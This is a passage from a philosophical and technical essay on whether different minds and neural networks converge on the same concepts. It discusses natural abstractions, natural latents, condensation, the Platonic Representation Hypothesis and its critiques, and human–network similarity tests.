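Sikorski and Liu think that automation can make science value-free in the relevant sense. Their example is a "robot scientist" from 2004 that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values affect how it forms and tests hypotheses. This is plausible for the steps the robot carries out. But the people who designed those steps also made choices, and Sterkenburg's analysis of the digit reader suggests that some of those choices will have been practical.

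### Shared values or shared purposes?

A cook and a poisoner want opposite things from a mushroom, but both need to know which ones are poisonous. With the same training, they could assign every mushroom the same probability of being poisonous and disagree only about how to treat the doubtful ones. The cook would throw out any mushroom with more than a slight chance of being poisonous, while the poisoner would want to be nearly certain before using one. They can therefore share a concept of poison without sharing any moral values. To sort the doubtful mushrooms as the cook does, a machine would have to weigh the harm of serving a poisonous mushroom against the waste of discarding a safe one in the same way. An engineer could enter that weighting as a number, and the machine wouldn't have to care whether anyone was poisoned. It would still share a bias with the cook, because a network's objective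 is part of its inductive bias even in the narrow sense.

Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow, so no laboratory test can settle it. To match people's judgements about weeds, a machine has to take their purposes into account, but it need not adopt them. An outsider can learn which birds the Nage group together as "witch birds" without believing in witches.

"Cruel" and "unfair" are more difficult. To apply them to new cases as people do, a machine would need at least an accurate model of what people object to. Because people disagree, the model would have to specify whose objections it describes. Such a model is enough if someone indifferent to cruelty could learn the pattern in these objections. If only those who care about cruelty can recognise the pattern, matching human use of these categories would require shared values.

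## Could the structure of the world lead different minds to the same concepts?

Different minds might share concepts because they live in the same world, whatever preferences they start with. A creature that cares nothing for justice may still need to tell trees from rocks. According to John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, some abstractions work so much better than the alternatives that many kinds of mind will end up using them. An *abstraction* here is a summary of a system that drops most of its details and keeps what helps to predict other things.

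### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three claims.

1. *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that is relevant far away.
2. *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

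A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but to predict its effect on the rest of a machine, an engineer usually needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. Because of noise, most other details have no predictable effect elsewhere. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse has to track where the cat is heading but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, and the same would be true of an animal with quite different goals.

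These summaries need not be fundamental, unlike Lewis's perfectly natural properties. Chan and colleagues think cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees, so "cappuccino" might qualify too.

Abstractability and convergence could be true while human-compatibility is false, in which case machines would agree with each other but not with us. Wentworth tested abstractability in a simulated network of randomly connected variables. According to a summary in the discussion of Wentworth's post, about three to ten numbers were enough to summarize the information that one region of 110 variables carried about a distant region. This supports abstractability in that simple setting, but it isn't evidence for or against human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

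### When one agent's variable translates into another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses four assumptions to prove a theorem about when concepts must correspond. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same surroundings with a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that the agent uses to explain what it observes.

1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observed variables. They give every possible combination of observations the same probability.
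2. They agree on a way to divide these observations into parts, X₁ and X₂.
3. Each agent's latent variable explains the whole connection between the parts. Once the agent knows its value, seeing X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂. This is the *mediation* condition. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent variable.
4. Alice's latent variable also meets the *redundancy* condition, which means that X₁ alone is enough to work out its value, and so is X₂ alone.

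A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell illustrated the idea with an art project in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). One artist covers a page with random green and purple lines. A second artist copies only the green lines and adds new purple ones at random. The pattern of green lines is a natural latent of the two pictures. Anyone can see it in either picture, and once we know it, one picture's purple lines don't help us guess the other's.

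The theorem is that Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can compute Alice's. This holds for any latent variable Bob uses that meets the mediation condition.

We can show that Bob's value determines Alice's by computing Alice's value in two ways. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each give her value, so the two results always agree. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so the results always agree in his model too. If we fix the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, and so are the two results. Independent results that could vary would sometimes differ. These never do, so each value of Bob's variable allows only one value of Alice's.

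Bob's variable may contain more than Alice's. He could use the whole first picture, including the purple lines. We could then extract the green lines from his variable, but we couldn't reconstruct his variable from hers. Translation works in both directions only if Bob's variable is also a natural latent.

Alice can get this guarantee only if her latent variable satisfies the redundancy condition, meaning it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, seeing it again adds nothing. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁, and the same argument applies to X₂.

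### A coin tossed 1,000 times

Few real cases meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias (probability of heads) 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 tosses and X₂ the last 500. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the tosses are independent once we know the bias.

The coin's bias approximately meets the redundancy condition. An estimate from 500 tosses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the bias, which is about 0.022 for a nearly fair coin. If one person sees 260 heads in the first half and another sees 251 in the second, they estimate the bias at 0.520 and 0.502. These estimates are close even though the two people saw none of the same tosses. They can't expect to agree on the third decimal place, though, so they share only a rounded version of the bias.

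Wentworth and Lorell work out a similar case in which a coin, equally likely to have any bias, is tossed in two batches of 1,000. The variable is whether the first batch had more heads than tails. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

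With too few observations, there may be no natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single tosses, again with every bias equally likely. The second toss matches the first with probability 2/3, so the tosses are correlated. But all four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so nothing we learn from one toss is certain to match what we learn from the other.

"Bird" works roughly like the coin's bias. Feathers or a beak are usually enough to identify a bird, and once we know an animal is a bird, seeing its beak hardly helps us predict whether it lays eggs. But webbed feet and a life on the water go together even among birds, so "bird" doesn't explain every connection between traits. The learner would also need narrower categories, such as "waterfowl", to explain the rest.

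### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows for such layers of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. If notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, the equations should go in a third notebook with both tags, so that a clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

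*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen at random from that topic's pair ("cat" and "dog", or "hammer" and "saw"). Recording the topic takes one bit, and each word takes one more. The table compares three ways of organising this information by how many bits a clerk has to fetch.

| Question about | No shared notebook | Topic notebook for all three words | Topic notebook for words 2 and 3 only |
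|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 6 | 4 | 5 |

No arrangement could beat the middle one on any question. Eisenstat proved that if two systems reach this ideal, their concepts correspond. More exactly, we can compute the contents of any notebook in one system from the notebooks in the other whose tags include all of its tags. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. The topic is a natural latent because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it.

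Not all data allow a good condensation. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance. One observer might summarise the path by its height at steps 250, 500 and 750, and another by its height at steps 200, 450 and 700. Neither observer's numbers have exact counterparts in the other's summary, but either observer could estimate each of the other's numbers from a few of their own. Eisenstat also sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a visual scene would allow a nearly perfect condensation of the kind he defines. This is a serious gap, because people and camera-based systems identify objects such as birds and chairs in visual scenes.

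There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner scored features taken from small language models, but did not test whether two systems with good scores have the same concepts. Demski argues that the theory ignores the amount of computation required, which matters to any real mind.

### What the agents must already share

Both theories assume that the agents start with some variables in common, as Demski (2026) points out in *Condensation and relevance*. For natural latents, the assumption is that the agents make the same predictions and divide the observations in the same way.

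The natural latents theorem requires that two agents make equal predictions, so it doesn't solve the older puzzles about induction. Someone who projects "grue" makes different predictions from someone who projects "green", and the no-free-lunch theorems apply while Alice and Bob are still learning to predict. The theorem covers only the later stage, when two agents predict equally well but might still have different concepts, like the zoo learners who sorted animals into birds and fliers.

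How we divide the observations matters just as much. Suppose Alice sees two of Kirchner's words and treats each as one part. Her natural latent is the topic. Bob has the same information but divides it differently. His first part is the first word, and his second part records whether each word comes first alphabetically in its pair ("cat" before "dog", "hammer" before "saw"). Bob can recover both words from his two parts, but his second part doesn't reveal the topic. His parts share only the alphabetical position of the first word, so that is his natural latent.

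Bob's division looks as contrived as the pebble predicate "matched". A defender of the hypothesis can argue that space and time provide a better way to divide the world. Physical influences pass between neighbouring places, and a patch of an eye or a camera sensor responds to light from one direction, so learners that sense the world locally have a reason to divide it similarly. This argument is plausible for gases and trees, but harder to apply to words, laws or friendships, which have no obvious parts laid out in space.

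### Senses, limits and goals

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood (2024) argues that when two systems do converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if it is otherwise identical to one with a colour camera. Limits on memory matter too, because a system that can store the right action for every situation doesn't need to group situations together.

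To show how goals could affect concepts, Harwood imagines a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. Players can move around the grid and flip squares from one color to the other. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Even if the players are otherwise identical and both must use short programs, Harwood expects the first to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to form "rim" and "middle".

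Harwood warns that if the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Wentworth answered in the comments on Harwood's essay that only the surroundings have to be similar. Different senses make convergence harder, but capable learners can overcome this. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Wentworth also accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if systems with different goals and limits failed to converge, but only if their goals required general abilities and the systems had acquired them. A player of Harwood's game doesn't need general abilities. On this view, reasoning without natural abstractions is possible but would take vastly more computation or data.

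Also, if each square in the game starts out black or white independently of the others, no square helps predict another. The grid then has no meaningful natural latent for a learner to discover, and all the useful groupings come from the scoring rules. Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

The example shows that goals can create concepts where the world has no divisions. This is a problem for human-compatibility because some of our categories may be like "rim", which depends on goals, rather than "temperature", which reflects the structure of the world.

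Even for a gas, which concepts are useful depends on how precisely an agent can measure and how much it can compute. Pressure seems useless to someone who only wants to know where one particular molecule will be in a minute. The usual reply is that collisions magnify tiny errors so quickly that, with any realistic instrument, only temperature, pressure and volume help. But an agent with almost perfect measurements and enough computing power could predict the molecule's path for longer, and would have a use for details that we ignore.

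People with the same biology can also develop different concepts in the same surroundings. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and some thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist. The navigators found the anthropologists' bird's-eye maps just as puzzling. But the anthropologists eventually worked out what the navigators meant, which suggests that people can learn useful concepts they would not have formed themselves.

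### A menu of useful abstractions

A weaker version of the hypothesis allows for such differences. It holds that the world has a limited set of useful abstractions and that each mind uses some of them. Wentworth argues in the same discussion that a mind's values affect which abstractions it uses but not which ones are available. An alien that observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. If it did have one, it would be the same as ours, because no other natural abstraction is almost but not quite "tree".

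Suppose a scatter of points forms six clumps, in two rows of three. One program might find all six clumps, another might merge them into two rows, and a third might merge them into three columns. The exact boundaries would differ slightly between programs, but we wouldn't expect a continuous range of groupings between six clumps and two rows.

A limited set of possible meanings would help explain how people learn words so quickly. If there were a million possible meanings and each example ruled out half of the remaining ones, twenty examples would be enough to find the right one. Without a limit, an enormous number of meanings could still fit the examples. The limit helps only if the learner already has the concepts in the set, so it acts as an inductive bias. The claim is that learners get this bias from the world rather than from each other.

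A further question is whether the available concepts are clearly separate or shade into one another. Chan and colleagues point out that a mind could track a gear's speed, its temperature or any weighted sum of the two, so gradually changing the weights would give endlessly many slightly different abstractions. Another commenter on the 2021 post compares concepts to a palette of 100 colours for storing a picture, where a small change in what matters should shift the best palette a little. Languages that draw the line between green and blue in different places fit this comparison. Animal species better fit Wentworth's picture of separate concepts, because there are few creatures halfway between a robin and a penguin.

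Concepts also change over time. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* stresses that high-level concepts have repeatedly split, merged or changed their boundaries as explanations improved, as "jade" did when it turned out to cover two minerals. Wentworth would reply that definitions and beliefs can change while the concept stays the same. When people found cells in wood under a microscope, they didn't decide that the things they had been calling trees were something else. This is convincing for trees, but treating every change as only a change of definition would make the hypothesis impossible to test.

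### Which step would fail?

If the hypothesis is true, the first three steps of the general argument still hold. Learners with different biases could still form different categories, particularly if they were weak or had narrow goals. But the last step, that matching human categories requires sharing human biases, would fail, because shared surroundings could also lead two learners to the same category.

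All these learners arguably share a bias, since they all prefer summaries that take little effort to use and predict well. That would keep the last step of the argument technically true, but a machine could have this preference without having our eyes, brains or upbringing.

If the structure of the world only narrows the possible concepts to a menu, a machine and a person might still use different ones from it. Someone would then have to get the machine to use the human ones, but that should take far less information than describing each human concept from scratch.

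Value concepts are the most doubtful case. One commenter on the 2021 post argues that we should expect to recover a human concept from the world only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, not on the history or biology of the people who use it. "Tree" is more likely to meet this condition than "justice". There may be natural abstractions related to justice, such as patterns in how cooperation succeeds or fails, but the human concept probably also depends on social instincts that evolved through a long series of accidents.

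The same commenter suggests, and Wentworth agrees, that such concepts could become natural if enough influential people use them. The concepts would then affect events far away, so anyone who wanted to predict those events would have a reason to learn them. Ideas of justice influence verdicts, strikes and wars, so a machine that had to predict these would need some grasp of what people consider just. But it would have to learn this by observing people, so it would be picking up our biases, in the wide sense of the word. A machine on a planet without people would have no reason to form a concept of justice, although it might well form one of trees.

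## Do separately trained networks converge on one representation?

If the structure of the world leads different minds to the same concepts, neural networks trained separately by different teams should develop similar internal representations. Researchers can check this more directly in networks than in people, because they can read every number in a network's representations. Some of the answer comes from theorems about which kinds of agreement the data can force.

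### Two factors that survive a rotation

Suppose a program draws pictures of pebbles. For each picture, it picks a size s and a shade c independently, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner sees only the pictures and tries to recover s and c.

If we plot the pebbles by size (s) and shade (c), they form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors, u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so, being Gaussian, they are independent. A program that picked u and v from the same bell curves could therefore draw the same pictures equally often, and the learner could not tell from any number of pictures whether the program had picked u and v or size and shade. A learner that settled on u and v would be like the speaker who started with "white" and "matched". It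 would have no separate feature for size, because making a pebble larger changes both u and v.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors that vary continuously. If size and shade were spread evenly between two limits, the cloud would be a square and a rotation would show. But we could hide the rotation by stretching each factor into a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. They conclude that a learner needs an inductive bias to pick one solution, and that the data must also have structure that matches the bias.

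A plain rotation keeps every distance the same, so learners with rotated axes would still agree about which pebbles are alike. They would disagree if one learner's round cloud had its outer rings turned further than its inner ones, because the cloud would look the same as before but some pebbles that were neighbours would end up far apart.

The theorem covers learners that see unconnected pictures without labels. A film of a pebble growing while its shade stays the same would offer a clue that size and shade are separate factors, but using that clue requires an assumption about how factors change over time. To see how much the problem matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods designed to separate factors. Random starting numbers and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the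 networks that separated factors well without labels for the true factors.

### When equal predictions fix the representation

Networks that learn to predict labels, or the next word of a text, are more constrained. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies networks that represent each input x as a list of M numbers, f(x), and each possible answer y as another list of M numbers, g(y). The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products to get a score, f(x)·g(y). The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The last step of many image classifiers and of language models such as GPT-2 has this form.

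The theorem applies if two networks give every answer the same probability for every input, and if the answers are varied enough, with at least M + 1 of them whose differences point in M independent directions. One network's representations are then a linear map of the other's, so we can turn one into the other by rotating, stretching and shearing the whole space.

The proof is short when M = 2 and the answers are "bird", "mammal" and "fish". For a picture of a bat, the log of the ratio of the probabilities of "mammal" and "fish" is f(x)·(g(mammal) − g(fish)). The ratio for "bird" and "fish" gives a second equation. Together they determine the two numbers in f(x), so f(x) is a linear function of the two log ratios. The other network has the same ratios, so its representation is also a linear function of them, and each representation is therefore a linear function of the other.

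Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, but Roeder and colleagues found signs of the effect. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers, which the theorem covers, correlated with each other much more closely than three earlier layers did. In networks trained on small photographs, the match improved with more data and larger networks.

Two networks' representations can match exactly under a linear map and still differ in which items are closest together. Suppose one network places a picture of a penguin at (0, 0), a mallard at (1, 0) and a seal at (0, 2), so the penguin is closer to the mallard than to the seal. A second network is identical except that the first coordinate of every picture is tripled and the first coordinate of every answer's vector is divided by three. It makes the same predictions, but its mallard is at (3, 0), so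 the penguin is now closer to the seal.

### When nearly equal predictions don't

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that the linear match can fail completely when predictions are only nearly equal. They did this by shuffling the positions of the answers.

A network could place four labels around a compass, with "cat" at north, "dog" at east, "truck" at south and "ship" at west. A second network could swap "dog" and "truck". Both represent a picture as a vector of length 1 pointing towards its label, and each label as a vector of length 10. For a picture of a cat, "cat" scores 10, the labels at east and west score 0, and the label at south scores −10. Both networks give "cat" a probability of about 99.99%. They differ only in how they divide the remainder. The first gives "dog" about 0.0045% and "truck"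 about 0.0000002%, and the second does the reverse.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is almost zero for these two networks, and lengthening the label vectors makes it as small as we like. Yet cats are next to dogs in one network's representation and opposite them in the other's. No linear map connects the two arrangements, because a linear map keeps opposite points opposite, and "cat" and "truck" are opposite only in the first.

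A classifier's information about whether a cat is more like a dog or a truck can lie entirely in the tiny probabilities it gives to wrong answers, which hardly affect its score. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between networks that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that networks close by this measure must have similar representations. They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, and found some that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks were closer by the stricter distance and had more similar representations. Good performance alone therefore doesn't guarantee a shared similarity structure, but something about large networks may still favour one.

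### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives, including some trained only on images and others only on text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

The researchers' main measure is *neighbour overlap*, the average fraction of nearest neighbours that two networks share. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. They then used a language model to find the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance.

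Better language models overlapped more with vision networks, sharing up to about 16% of neighbours. That is about sixteen times the chance level, but most neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether those differences are noise or real disagreement. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also resembled each other more than weaker ones did.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for just a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and a preference for simple functions narrows the choice further. The paper also proves convergence for an idealised world in which every observation records an event without losing information. The proof covers networks that learn by judging which observations occur close together. In the ideal case, the similarity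 such a network assigns to two events is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If robins and nests each appear 1% of the time, chance would put them together 0.01% of the time. If they actually appear together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 50 and the similarity is the logarithm of 50. Images and text that both recorded events without loss would give the same ratio, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

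*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them. This objection can be answered in the idealised world of the proof, where representations converge on one particular similarity structure. But the proof doesn't cover real captions, which leave out most of what a picture contains, or sentences that no photograph can convey, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" (an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer). In a further test, more detailed captions did raise the agreement between language models and vision networks, as we would expect if lost information were part of the problem.

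### How much of the agreement is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real similarity.

One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. *Global* measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the networks' similarities between all pairs of items. For two unrelated networks, the CKA score grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, and this ratio was as high as 8 in the comparison of pictures and captions. Neighbour overlap is a *local* measure, based only on each item's nearest neighbours, and its chance level doesn't depend on width.

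The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 12 and 30 layers, that is the highest of 360 scores. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, so each picture gets a random one, and recalculate the best score. They repeat this many times to see what scores chance produces. The threshold t is the score that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. They then convert the real score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or to zero if s is below t. With a threshold of 0.30, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

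Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision network and one language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two networks matched more closely in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

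### Structure, distance and the choice of layer

Two replies followed in the autumn of 2026. In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

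They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 items it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. This score also rose with model size after the same correction for chance. Across the 204 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. For a 10% difference in length, their mildest setting reduces the weight to 0.91, a setting ten times as strict reduces it to 0.39, and one a hundred times as strict reduces it to 0.00007. Under these settings, the average neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score fell almost in parallel. Some fall was inevitable, since the weights can only lower a score. But the rise with model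 size also flattened, both locally and globally, which is more informative. This suggests that networks converge on which things go together, at every scale, and much less on how far apart they are.

The global half of that conclusion is doubtful because the tree score is largely a second measure of local agreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) noted that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. If the tree left out the link from a robin to its nearest neighbour, we could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing the robin's other link in the resulting loop. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they increased with model size.

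Shi and colleagues also question whether the 2026 correction removed only chance similarity. The threshold for a best match depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matched best. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the score now falls with model size instead of rising. Something similar happened in three of the four families of language models they tested. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA score with vision networks.

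| Family of language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, but their results don't restore the case for convergence. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers separately before choosing the best would preserve the trend for LLaMA-1, but it reversed to −0.88. Two of the families also had only three model sizes.

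Neighbour overlap is also sensitive to how the data are prepared and how many items are compared. When Shi and colleagues skipped the standard step of clipping extreme values, the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer went from 0.84 to −0.92. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, had found that overlap collapses on large test sets, and Shi and colleagues saw it fall from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of pictures grew from 256 to 16,384. With more pictures, the ten nearest are much closer to the original, so networks have to agree about finer differences to score well. But the overlap expected by chance falls even faster. The score is about twice the chance level with 256 pictures and about fourteen times with 16,384, so the networks' agreement is real, though coarse.

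The main language models in these studies date from around 2023, and today's much larger models may not produce the same numbers.

### Why neighbours might match when distances don't

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for the local agreement. They suppose that each thing has a few attributes from a long list, and that a network represents it by adding up one direction in its space for each attribute. A robin and a gull share feathers and flight, so their sums point in similar directions, while the sum for a bicycle points elsewhere. One network may give more weight to flight and another to feathers, which changes the distances. But things that share many attributes remain neighbours in both networks, as long as the directions for different attributes are nearly at right angles and there isn't too much noise.

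One test of this used a second, simpler network to break each representation into a small number of active features. These features often agreed across pictures and text better than the original representations did. Agreement between language models and other text networks was also higher for common words than for rare ones. The pattern fitted an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error.

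The explanation assumes one list of attributes for all networks. By the ugly duckling theorem, counting shared attributes ranks things by similarity only after something has determined which attributes to count. If networks arrive at much the same list, we still need to know whether they got it from the world or from us.

### Agreement among networks with a common upbringing

The networks in these studies have much in common. Most of the vision networks and all the main language models are *transformers*, a family of architectures. They learn from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. A network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text may share no data, but photographers and writers attend to many of the same things. Inductive bias in the wide sense includes the data people select, so the networks that agree in these studies also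 share a bias.

Some results suggest that what networks have in common affects how similar their representations are. Huh and colleagues found higher agreement with language models in CLIP, a family of vision networks trained on pictures with captions, and the agreement fell after further training on image classification. Bangachev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that similar training objectives make networks more alike. Shi and colleagues measured trends implying that a test set 64 times as large cuts neighbour overlap by about 90% between vision and language models, nearly 60% between two vision models, and only about 4% between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. Networks with more in common matched in finer detail. These comparisons don't separate the effect of data from that of architecture, and two vision networks may also match more closely because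 they process the same picture, while a caption omits some of the picture's details.

Huh and colleagues also suggest that researchers' preferences may cause some of the convergence. Developers often want systems that reason as people do, so they keep the designs that come closest. They also favour designs that run well on the available hardware. These choices could lead networks to converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

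Networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people. The faint patterns that fooled one image classifier often fooled others, so those networks shared features that people don't use. Even if all networks converged completely, their similarity structure might differ from ours. Researchers have to compare it with human judgements to find out whether it does.

### What would the shared representation be about?

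Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if two networks had identical similarity structures, this wouldn't tell us what their internal states represent. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. A state might usually occur when a system sees a dog, but also occur when it sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the second case is an error. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", which would make the second case correct. It also correlates with the pattern of light that dogs reflect, so correlation alone gives us no reason to choose "dog" over these alternatives.

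One influential reply is that a state's content depends on its function, or what the system uses it for. If the state evolved because it helped animals deal with dogs, it represents dogs, and a response to a horse is a mistake. Networks have no such evolutionary history, so Landau and Keren turn to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. On this view, we would have to find out which parts of a network use the state and how that use helps the network succeed at a task. Similarity scores such as CKA and neighbour overlap don't measure how a state is used.

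A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can defend only the weaker claim that networks share a statistical structure, without claiming anything about meaning. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis allows this reading, and object only to drawing conclusions about reality itself from the shared structure.

The objection also matters in practice, because two image classifiers that both recognised wolves by the snow behind them could have perfectly aligned representations, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the error. To find it, researchers would have to show the classifiers a wolf on grass, or change the part of each network that responds to snow and see whether its answers changed.

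## How closely do vision networks' categories match people's?

To compare networks with people, researchers give both the same test.

### Choosing the odd one out

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells them in what respect to compare the objects, but the third object provides some context. A penguin and a seal go together if the third object is a bicycle, but perhaps not if it is a mallard. Researchers measure how similar two objects are by how often people keep them together across many different third objects.

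Many studies use THINGS, a database with photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Researchers have collected 4.7 million human choices about sets of three of these objects. About 1.06 billion such sets are possible, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers fit a statistical model to these choices to estimate the rest.

We can calculate a network's choice from its representations. Suppose a network represents a robin as (5, 3), a bat as (6, 1) and a toy duck as (4, 7). To get a similarity score for two pictures, we multiply their numbers entry by entry and add the products. For the robin and the bat, this is 5 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 33.

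| Pair | Similarity score | Object left over |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and toy duck | 41 | Bat |
| Robin and bat | 33 | Toy duck |
| Bat and toy duck | 31 | Robin |

The robin and the toy duck have the highest score, so the bat is the network's odd one out. A person might choose the toy duck because it is the only one that was never alive. Random guessing would match a person's choice one time in three.

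*Representational similarity analysis* is the usual name for correlating two whole lists of similarities, as with the 190 pairs in the bird example. For THINGS, each list covers about 1.7 million pairs.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how often any model can match them. If 60 out of 100 people choose the toy duck, 30 the bat and 10 the robin, a model that gives one answer can match at most 60% of them. The average of this limit over many triplets is called a *noise ceiling*. A model that scores 55% when the ceiling is 60% is only 5 percentage points below the best possible score.

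Disagreement between people doesn't explain all the networks' errors. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) tested networks on triplets on which people should agree strongly. Networks trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, still made many errors. Networks trained on much larger data sets, most of which paired pictures with text, made almost none.

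### A network as a participant

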